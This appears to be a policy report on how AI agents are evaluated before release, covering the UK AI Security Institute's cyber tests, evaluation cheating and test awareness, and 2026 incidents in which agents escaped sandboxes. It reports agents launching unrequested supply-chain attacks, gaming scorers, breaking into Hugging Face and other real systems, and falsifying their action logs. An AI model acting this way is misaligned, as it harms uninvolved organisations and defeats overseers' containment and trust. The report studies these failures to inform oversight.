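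Josh Gottheimer, a sponsor of the American AI Security Act, argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. His argument is good where tests rely on classified knowledge of weapons or attack methods, but weaker for much of the remaining work. For example, a private laboratory can test whether an agent follows hidden instructions without a clearance.

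Democrats will take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Any bill that has not passed by then will have to be reintroduced.

### Audits under state law

Some states already have binding rules, according to Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie. Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. California relies on developers' own accounts, while Illinois will also require annual independent audits of compliance, starting in 2028.

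An Illinois auditor could find that a developer had skipped a test it was supposed to run. But the compliance audits are annual and don't test each model before release, so customers could use a model for months before an auditor looked at how its developer had assessed it.

Congress could also remove these duties before they begin. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were drafting a proposal in September that would override state AI laws. The proposal would also let the federal government block unsafe models and give developers the right to challenge its decisions in court. Hashim and colleagues say that three other proposals, SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER, would leave stronger state laws in place.

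## How the UK AI Security Institute tests agents, and what follows from its findings

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is not a regulator and imposes no legal duty on developers. It sees unreleased models only because developers agree to share them, and it does not certify or block models. Even if AISI used the frontier developer's model to break into most of the 40 simulated networks, it could not stop the developer from releasing that model in Britain. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, adds that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that companies will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act when public and company safety assessments differ.

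### From summit promises to regular access

The arrangement dates from 2023. That October, Prime Minister Sunak objected to developers "marking their own homework" but said Britain would not rush to regulate (Sunak, 2023, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*). A week later, at the Bletchley Park summit, he announced that governments and companies had agreed to work together on testing new models before release (Sunak, 2023, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*). According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?*, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic had promised AISI access to their latest models before release. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies made further voluntary promises about managing severe risks.

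AISI's *Fourth progress report* describes the institute's first published results, which came from models that were already public. By the end of 2024, AISI and its US counterpart were together testing unreleased models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

The institute took its present name in February 2025. *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, the speech announcing the change, lists chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and the loss of human control among the institute's subjects. Kyle added that its scientists "are not deciding what counts as bias or discrimination". The hiring firm therefore cannot expect AISI to check how its agent ranks applicants.

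AISI's budget is roughly eight times that of the equivalent American body, which has about $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). But a larger budget does not guarantee access to models, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn that AISI's access before deployment has been under threat.

### One evaluation, from access to publication

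AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It had early access to the model, according to Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment*. The exact version matters because developers may keep changing a model after testers have seen it. A month later, AISI tested a newer version, which scored higher.

Testers also have to decide which safeguards to leave on. In later tests of OpenAI models, AISI worked without the cyber classifiers, filters meant to detect and block hacking. The scores therefore measure the models' ability, and an ordinary customer would face more obstacles.

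The agent then needs a task and a safe place to attempt it. AISI built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", in which a complete attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that people would need 20 hours to complete the attack. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* explains that testers directed the model to attack and gave it access to the network, so the test measured the model's capability to attack, not its propensity to do so.

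Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached that limit, so AISI expects that it would have done better with a larger budget.

AISI ran the test ten times. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of the ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The average is useful because an agent that regularly completes 22 steps may need little human help to finish.

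| Simulated network | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower, an industrial control system | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |

The results for the newer version come from AISI's May post, as quoted in ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. The figure for GPT-5.5 is less certain because its source, Tech Jacks Solutions, could not open AISI's original post to confirm it. However, AISI does list GPT-5.5 as the second model to complete one of its network simulations.

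Ten attempts leave a lot of uncertainty. With three successes, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. If the two versions were equally capable, there would still be a 37% probability of a gap at least as large as that between three and six successes, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small samples. The newer version's three successes in Cooling Tower are better evidence of progress, because no model had completed that simulation before. But the earlier version's failure there showed little about its skill with industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network.

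More attempts would narrow the uncertainty, but each one takes time and computing power. AISI has released a tool called optstop, which stops a test once the estimate is precise or stable enough.

After the runs, evaluators can review the *transcripts*, which record what the agent wrote and did. AISI has published two tools for this, Inspect Scout and Transect. The review can change how a score should be read, because AISI found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations.

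AISI can then give its findings to the developer. It has described its work with Anthropic and OpenAI to improve the security of their models as voluntary. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say its pre-deployment evaluations have identified dozens of vulnerabilities. AISI publishes many of its results on its blog. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and AISI published its results later that month.

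### What the simulations show about a defended network

AISI concluded from the April test that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had gained access to them. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network, because "The Last Ones" had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm.

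Alarms can greatly reduce an agent's chance of success over repeated attempts. An agent with a 30% chance of success on each independent attempt has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five. If each failed attempt carries a 50% risk that the defenders notice and shut the agent out, that chance falls to about 46%. It would fall further if the defenders could also interrupt an attempt in progress.

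AISI therefore built a harder network, Zero Energy, and published the results on 1 December. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the network imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research and has separate zones for office work, administration and research. Software on its computers detects and blocks some attacks. AISI did not plant a route for the agent to find. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cybersecurity agency, helped review the design.

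Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the research zone in all 12 attempts. The earlier GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 attempts that ran to the end, and an unrelated fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, never succeeded. Twelve successes in 12 attempts support a true success rate above about 78% at 95% confidence, so GPT-6.2 Astra could still fail occasionally.

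This result weakens the objection that AI agents can only break into networks that someone has deliberately left open. It does not show how agents would perform against a defended network, because Zero Energy had no security team and no incident response by humans or AI. It had no cloud services or real users, and AISI had turned off one of Windows' built-in protections for technical reasons. The agents started without login credentials, but a configuration error gave them more initial access than AISI intended.

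Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the results do not prove that AI can "reliably compromise any hardened organization today". Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* also reports his view that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. Both statements can be true because many real organisations are not hardened.

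On a real network, an attack's success may depend on how long it takes. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes. A security team on duty around the clock would have several hours to notice the attack. If an office closed at 7 p.m. and nobody monitored its systems overnight, an attack that began at closing and matched the fastest run would finish soon after midnight.

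The Engadget article *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. A law that named Zero Energy as the pass mark for release would have needed a new test within weeks. AISI plans to strengthen the network's isolation and to test agents from both outside and inside it.

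### GPT-6 Astra's unrequested attacks

In the network simulations, testers told the agents to attack. AISI's September evaluation of GPT-6 Astra instead measured the agent's propensity to attack targets outside the scope of its task. AISI was looking for *supply-chain attacks*, in which an attacker tampers with software that other organisations rely on. All the targets were simulated.

According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-5.5 never completed a supply chain attack, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2%. AISI then explicitly limited the task to a list of local targets. GPT-6 Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target, so vague instructions cannot explain all of the behaviour.

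GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Similarly, if an employer's software automatically answered "proceed" whenever the hiring agent asked about a rejection, the request for confirmation would protect nobody.

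The 29.2% figure comes from tests that AISI ran without the cyber classifiers, so it is not an estimate of how often customers will see such attacks. Help Net Security notes that OpenAI's standard safeguards should block this behaviour. AISI considers the main limitation to be that the model may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently. After reading the transcripts and considering earlier incidents, AISI concluded that the model might attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

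OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) assesses the same model more favourably, describing it as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags as GPT-5.6 Sol for the more severe kinds of misaligned behaviour.

Both findings can be right, because OpenAI's simulation drew on its staff's coding work, while AISI tested hacking. An agent that stays within bounds when repairing a program may exceed them when trying to win a security exercise. Differences in capability may also explain part of the gap. An agent has to be both willing and able to complete an attack, so GPT-5.6 Sol may have failed at some attacks it tried. However, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra completed more attacks than the older models and also engaged in unsanctioned attack activity more often.

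AISI's result is more relevant to someone who wants to use the model in cybersecurity, while OpenAI's is more relevant to a company that wants a coding assistant. However, OpenAI later cautioned that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

### What the developer had to do with the findings

AISI tested both Astra models before their release but published its results afterwards.

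| Model and test | Version AISI tested | Release | AISI's publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, unrequested attacks | Before public release | 3 September 2026 | 28 September 2026 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Zero Energy | Pre-release version, according to OpenAI | Mid-November 2026 | 1 December 2026 |

Some customers could therefore have used GPT-6 Astra for 25 days before AISI published its own account of the model's attacks. Some could have had an earlier warning, because Gooding described violations of scope in independent tests when she covered the release in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the interval was about two weeks, according to TRT Haber's *yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte aştı*.

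British law did not require OpenAI to act on AISI's findings, whether by delaying the release, retraining the model, replying to AISI or telling its customers. Any effect on the release depended on OpenAI's judgement and on whatever it had agreed with AISI.

OpenAI released both models with safeguards that AISI had not included in its tests. It classed GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, which it uses to set safeguards for dangerous capabilities. It also added monitoring for misaligned behaviour whenever customers' agents use tools. TRT Haber reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with stricter protections against high-risk cyber requests and requires extra vetting for wider access. These measures address the risk that AISI identified, but they do not prove that OpenAI acted because of AISI's findings.

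AISI's findings may have more legal effect in the EU than in the UK, because OpenAI has signed the Code of Practice. If AISI was one of OpenAI's external evaluators and had given the company a report by 3 September, OpenAI had to pass it to the AI Office, as far as confidentiality allowed. The AI Office could then have asked why OpenAI considered the remaining risk acceptable, and no British authority has a comparable power to demand an answer.

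### Best practice and the international network

AISI is also trying to influence what developers do before outside testing. On 12 October, it published its views on technical best practice for frontier developers, including which practices they most urgently need. AISI says it will work with industry and others to develop these practices. Like the NIST framework, this guidance is voluntary.

AISI disclosed that agents in one of its own evaluations had acted against real people and organisations on the live internet, and on 1 October it described security changes to its testing environment.

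Before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, AISI is due to publish details of new international standards for discussion, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The standards may have to describe the best methods available rather than methods known to work. In their 30 November *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), assessed current safety techniques and found "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

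AISI works on this problem with similar bodies in other countries through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In July 2025, AISI reported on a joint agent-testing exercise that covered fraud, cybersecurity threats and leaks of sensitive information. The work on leaks is the most useful to the hiring firm, whose agent might reveal one applicant's interview notes to another.

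The network has since turned to agreeing on methods. AISI published an account of the network's points of consensus and open questions in February 2026, and another on best practice after a meeting in Seoul in July. Results would be easier to compare if, for example, all the institutes scored refusals the same way.

AISI also has agreements with individual countries. It issued a joint statement with Germany in June and tested the Kimi K3 model's cyber capabilities with CAISI in July.

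### Whether Britain will legislate

Labour's election manifesto promised binding regulation for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. The party had not introduced a bill by December 2025, according to LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025). The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in evidence to Parliament on 8 July 2026 that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach. But he noted that AISI was already receiving recent frontier models before deployment, as eWeek reports.

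Two parliamentary committees have since asked for more. On 14 September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator. The regulator could test new systems before they reach the market and withdraw risky ones, according to Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*. The committee focused mainly on discrimination, privacy and people's ability to obtain a remedy, so its proposals could apply to the hiring agent. Ludlam and her co-authors, who are lawyers, doubt that one body would have enough specialist knowledge to cover every sector.

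The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee focused on frontier models in its report of 18 November and called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session, with a regulator separate from AISI. According to the Society for Computers and Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the regulator could require independent verification of a developer's safety claims, pause high-risk training and testing, and delay or prohibit deployment. Ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, and AISI would supply the technical evidence.

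Under this proposal, the frontier developer could no longer set its own 40% threshold and judge whether it had met that threshold. The committee heard that companies now apply different safety thresholds to their models.

Outside groups disagree about whether AISI should become the regulator. ControlAI, a campaign group, wants AISI to have the authority to enforce safety standards. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues that this would threaten AISI's standing as a trusted technical body.

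The Tony Blair Institute's concern is reasonable while access is voluntary, because developers might stop sharing versions of their models without safeguards if the same officials could use the results to ban them. A legal right of access would only reduce the problem, since developers could still comply slowly or volunteer less. Keeping the regulator separate from AISI, as the committee proposes, would help only partly, because developers would soon treat AISI's tests as part of enforcement if the regulator relied on its evidence to block releases.

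British law would also have limited reach. The committee acknowledges that most leading developers are based in the United States or China. A regulator could keep a model off the British market but could not easily stop an American company from training it or selling it elsewhere. With an open-weight model, the regulator would have to act before the developer published the files, because anyone could then download and run the model.

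In the government's latest statement, on 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that he would chair a new cabinet committee on AI and seek an international agreement during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. He did not announce an AI bill. One of his four principles is that independent experts can check how developers manage risks. For now, 10 Downing Street is asking companies to be transparent and offering them AISI's help with independent evaluation, which they are free to refuse.

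## Why a passed test may not predict what an agent does

The EU, American and British arrangements all use test results to predict what an agent will do once customers have it. The prediction can fail even if the tester is skilled, honest and independent. The score may depend on how much computing power the tester used. The agent may have cheated, or noticed that it was being tested. Customers may also run a system that nobody tested.

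### The budget and the scaffold change the score

An agent that runs out of tokens halfway through a task gets the same score as one that could never have done it. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in mid-2026, tested models on the same cyber tasks with different token budgets. It reports the results as an *80% time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes four times out of five, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The leading models' horizon rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task to about 14 hours with 50 million.

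AISI also found that the number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly in line with the time a person would need. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week's work billions. A token cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. No model completed "The Last Ones", the 32-step network attack, with a limit below 30 million tokens. If AISI had capped its April test at 2.5 million, Mythos Preview would presumably have scored zero out of ten instead of three.

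The token budget could determine the frontier developer's risk tier. If 8 of the model's 28 failed attacks on the simulated networks ended because it ran out of tokens, its score with a larger budget could be anywhere from 30% to 50%, a range that includes the developer's 40% threshold.

A small budget can also hide the difference between two models, which matters for the Code's exception for similarly safe models. One recent model in AISI's tests went from about 40 minutes to 4 hours with the larger budget, while the leading models went from 2 hours to 14. The gap between them grew from 80 minutes to 10 hours, although the ratio rose only from 3 to 3.5. Earlier work by AISI and the evaluation company Irregular found that recent models can benefit from 10 to 50 times more tokens, whereas many older ones soon stopped improving. A budget that was large enough for a model released in early 2025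 may therefore be too small for its successor.

Test results also depend on the scaffold. *Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* covers up to 12 models on seven benchmarks and varies the token budget, whether the scaffold condenses the record of earlier work so that the agent can keep going, and whether it lets the agent submit more than one answer. Customers who write their own scaffolds can change the last two after release.

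More tokens do not improve results on every task. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual token budget. AISI thinks the gains are largest where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. The hiring agent can check whether a calendar slot is free, but it cannot check whether a nurse it rejected would have been good at the job. A larger budget would probably do little to improve its rankings.

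### Cheating makes a score hard to read

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as reaching a goal through a shortcut that the task forbids or was not meant to allow. AISI used an automated monitor to check records of cyber tests and found that every model had tried to cheat in some runs. The rates ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder. AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because the monitor can miss cases. AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it cheated, and suspects that training methods matter more.

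In June 2026, METR, an independent evaluation organisation, could not get a usable result from its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated. The tests used software tasks to measure the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. The model exploited faults in the tests so often that the result depended on how METR scored those runs (METR, 2026).

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
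|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR's tasks measure reliably |

Counting a run in which the model cheated as a failure can understate its ability, because it might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting the run as a success credits the model with writing software when it found hidden answers instead. Discarding such runs removed all the data on several long tasks, which were the most informative. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend, to conclude that the model was not far beyond its competitors.

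How a test should score cheating depends on what the test is for. If an employer wants to know whether an agent can build a payroll program, a stolen solution should count as a failure. A test of whether the agent stays within its instructions should record the theft itself, regardless of the program's quality. A developer could report both results separately, but a single pass rate combines them.

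The hiring agent could cheat less dramatically. Suppose its instructions require a recruiter to confirm each rejection, but the agent fills in the confirmation field itself. The agent would still get full marks on a test that scores only the final shortlist.

### Models that reason about the test

A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would at work. Suppose the hiring agent recognises 80% of its trials as tests and never opens applicants' health records in those trials, but does so in 5% of the rest. The firm would measure a rate of 1% across all trials, but the rate in employers' use would be 5%. More trials of the same kind would make the firm more confident in the 1% figure without correcting it.

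There is good evidence that models can gather and use such clues. In April 2026, AISI put an open-source agent in a sealed environment on its research platform. Despite AISI's countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name and reconstructed part of the institute's research timeline. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning extensively about the test environment. Neither case establishes how often models pass a test because they recognise that they are being tested. That rate is hard to measure because evaluators cannot guarantee that the same model will believe a comparison setting is real.

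An agent can also mistake a real system for a simulated one, and this has already had consequences. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Mythos 5 reached the real internet. The model reasoned that its planned action would be unacceptable if the internet were real. It then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026, and went ahead. An older model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real company, but this did not make it stop. A newer research model did stop when it worked out that its target was real. Anthropic cautions that three incidents are not a controlled comparison.

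A clean test result may therefore mean that an agent behaves well or that it has learned to hide its bad behaviour. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's bad behaviour was fairly open, because OpenAI's monitoring could catch it. METR says it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. It does not think a traditional pre-release evaluation can distinguish between the two explanations, because evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

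### The tested model is not the deployed system

Tests without safeguards can overstate the danger to ordinary users. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a test the company built after the July breach to measure how readily a model compromises infrastructure during hacking tasks. This tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal software and system prompt.

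OpenAI measured the reduction for its own product and on one kind of task. The hiring firm writes its own scaffold and system prompt, so it cannot assume that it gets the same protection.

A mistake can also do more damage in deployment than in testing, once the hiring firm has given the model an email account or an employer has connected it to payroll. The firm's tests before sale can miss this added risk if an employer's permissions or data differ from those in the test.

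Only a test of the complete system, with the permissions and kind of data it will have in use, addresses this problem directly. The company closest to the customer is usually responsible for that test, but it tends to have the smallest testing budget and the least access to the model.

### When a test does the harm

In July 2026, OpenAI ran several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, intending each agent to work alone and without internet access. The agents found weaknesses in an internal service for installing software, which let them exchange messages and reach the internet. From 10 to 13 July, without being told to attack Hugging Face, they used stolen credentials and previously unknown flaws to break into it and obtain limited private data.

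OpenAI let two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigate on its premises for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were on the unauthorised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task but took part anyway, though OpenAI found some that refused.

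OpenAI says a primary motive for the break-in was to look up solutions online, whereas METR concludes that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Both accounts connect the behaviour to tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. Most of the agents already had the right answer by cheating, but reasoned that the scorer would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's scorer did not check this, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

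Anthropic then searched its own records of 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet, and found six in which a Claude model had broken into real systems, belonging to three organisations. Irregular, Anthropic's testing partner, had built the test environment. According to the models' prompt, the environment had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left it connected. In the most serious case, Claude reached a database containing several hundred rows of a company's production data. In another, 15 real systems ran malicious software that Claude had published. In a later, larger review, Anthropic counted four incidents and found no others as severe.

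AISI's incident came from a comparison of two simulated networks, for which it ran seven models a total of 122 times. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2, in 1 of its 35 runs. These rates are poor estimates of how often each model misbehaves, because later agents picked up instructions and accounts that an earlier one had left behind. In the worst case, an agent invented several people to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

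| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Blocked, but the agents got around the controls | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
| Missing safeguards | Production classifiers and monitoring of the agents' reasoning | Classifiers and monitoring used after release | Developers' cyber classifiers and monitoring built for the test |
| Discovery | OpenAI's alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion | Anthropic's review of old records; two of the organisations had noticed nothing | AISI's general security monitoring, on the fourth day of the activity |

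With the filters off, the tester depends on the test environment to contain the agent. Containment failed at OpenAI and was not in place at Anthropic, and AISI had chosen to allow internet access.

### Duties that begin too late

Providers must complete most pre-deployment duties by the time they place a model or system on the market. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so it had no launch date to serve as a deadline for evaluation. Its agents left their first unauthorised message during a training run on 12 May, two months before the attack. One of Anthropic's incidents also involved an internal research model.

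A duty tied to release misses such cases, however strict it is. AISI warns, based on the summer's incidents, that harm may come from capable agents in research or privileged-access settings as well as from people who misuse public models. The EU's exemption for testing and development widens this gap, although the Commission disputes how far the exemption reaches.

The agents did their damage during evaluations, which involve running the model with tools. A rule that required developers to evaluate a model before running it with tools would therefore be circular. A duty that applied before the evaluation would have to cover how well the developer has isolated the agents, who watches them, and who can stop them. The developer could base these conditions on what its previous model could do, with a margin for improvement, and tighten them as results came in.

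The Code of Practice already partly addresses this, since signatories run lighter tests during development and must protect against models that try to copy themselves out of the company. It is weaker on the danger seen in July, when the agents attacked another company without copying the model out.

There are good arguments against extending the law to require approval for every experiment. Existing laws on computer misuse and data protection already apply when a test damages someone else's systems, and the known harm was limited. Heavy duties could also lead developers to run gentler tests, which would make their models look safer than they are. These arguments are less persuasive against a basic duty to contain and monitor tests, because the affected organisations had not agreed to take any of the risk, and two of them did not know anything had happened until Anthropic told them.

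The present timing works better for the hiring firm. Its agent can do little harm until an employer connects it to real data, as long as the firm tests it with invented applicants and a closed email account. If the test agent has a live account, it can send a trial rejection to a real nurse.

### Remedies and their limits

Giving agents larger budgets is the obvious way to correct scores that are too low. AISI now tests leading models at several budgets, including very large ones for the hardest tasks, and is trying to predict results at large budgets from runs at smaller ones. But if the score is still rising when the budget runs out, it is only a lower bound on what the agent can do. Large budgets can also make a test more dangerous. OpenAI found that agents using an extremely large amount of reasoning drove the Hugging Face incident, and that some turned to riskier methods as they used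 more reasoning.

Longer runs produce longer transcripts, which makes cheating harder to find. AISI reads the transcripts before it publishes capability results. It cannot rely on asking the agent, because models did not reliably admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often omits the cheating too.

METR had about 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face incident, many of them millions of tokens long, which was more than people could read. It relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although agents running that model had taken part in the attack. METR found errors in the analysis and says it could not rule out deception. Agents had also falsified part of the record of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts. The falsifications METR found were all small and obvious, but subtler ones would have been harder to notice.

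Developers and AISI have also tightened their test environments. AISI now requires a reason for giving an agent internet access. It is also adding monitoring that can block an action during the test, and checks that each task has a permitted solution. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI has separated its test machines further and paused some training for two weeks. These measures would probably have prevented Anthropic's incidents, which began with an open connection. They offer less assurance against agents that find unknown flaws, because the agents that escaped from OpenAI's environment did so even though OpenAI had tested it. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) say that better security alone will not prevent similar incidents.

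Making the test environment safer does not make the result more representative. Cutting off the internet removes many of the tools and distractions that an agent would encounter at work, and may make it easier for the agent to recognise that it is being tested.

In a staged release, the developer gives the agent to a few customers before everyone else. This is the best way to learn how it behaves with real tools and data, but it can still miss rare failures. The six harmful runs that Anthropic first reported amount to about 1 in 23,500. If 50 early customers each gave an agent 200 tasks, a failure that rare would have about a 35% chance of appearing at least once. The first customers may also be more careful than later ones. And a staged release begins after development and internal testing, which is when the 2026 incidents happened.

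Monitoring after release covers far more tasks than any test, and it covers the system customers actually use. OpenAI says its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI had already used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors.

An alert is also useful only if someone acts on it. On 27 June, a monitoring tool warned OpenAI about the agents' message board, but the staff on call decided to let the evaluation continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. The hiring agent could send dozens of wrongful rejections even in that time.

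## How far developers' own evaluation reports can be relied on

An employer choosing an AI agent for hiring usually knows only what the vendor has written about its own tests, and an official reading a Model Report is often in a similar position. The law may accept such a report even when it is weak evidence. How much a reader should trust it depends on how much the developer discloses and what outsiders find when they check.

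### What developers disclose

Most companies that sell agents publish little about safety testing. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) records 45 facts about each of 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025. The researchers relied on public documents, demonstrations and correspondence with developers, and did not test the agents. The companies had four weeks to correct the entries, but gave substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents.

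- For 25 agents, they found no published results from internal safety tests.
- For 23, they found no information about outside testing. Only three had documented outside tests.
- Four had a system card about the agent itself, not just the underlying model: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.
- Of the 240 safety entries, eight for each agent, 135 were blank.

The gaps were largest for agents sold to businesses, where 66% of the safety entries were blank, compared with 44% for chat products. Business vendors mostly treated safety as a matter of compliance and data security. HubSpot, for example, had an outside firm try to break into its Breeze agents, but published neither the method nor the results. The index excludes agents built for one field, so it would not cover the hiring agent, but an employer could easily have the same problem if that agent's vendor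 offered a certificate for storing CVs securely and no figures on how the agent ranks people.

The index measures what an outsider can find out, so a blank entry does not prove that nobody tested the agent. The developer may have kept its results private or shown them only to customers.

In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute assessed eight frontier developers against the Code's requirements for outside testing. It relied partly on the companies' own answers to a survey.

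| Developer and model | Outside testers | Longest access before release | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | AISI and Apollo | Less than a week, according to Charnock and colleagues | Anthropic could review and redact |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Nine named organisations, including METR, CAISI and AISI | Two to three weeks | OpenAI had to approve reports on tests before release |
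| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not named | Three to five weeks | Google's staff rated the severity of the findings and wrote the reports |
| xAI, Grok 4 | Not named | More than five weeks | xAI could review and redact |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | An academy under a Chinese ministry | Not stated | Testers could publish after release without approval |
| Meta, Llama 4; DeepSeek, R1; Alibaba, Qwen3-Max | None mentioned | Not stated | Not stated |

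These findings do not show that anyone broke the Code, because Meta and DeepSeek have not signed it and some of the models came out before it existed. The comparison does show that length of access is a poor measure of scrutiny. xAI gave its testers the most time, but readers cannot judge the testers' work without knowing who they were. OpenAI's outside tests finished only after the company had deployed GPT-5 widely among its own staff, too late to prevent harm from internal use.

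A developer can also publish many scores that have little to do with the risks in the Code. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort 194,955 questions from six well-known benchmarks by the capabilities and propensities that the Code lists. They checked the method against a sample of 597 questions labelled by human experts. On average, 61.6% of the relevant questions tested whether a model makes things up, and 31.2% tested whether its performance is reliable. None tested whether a model can evade human oversight, copy itself or carry out AI research on its own.

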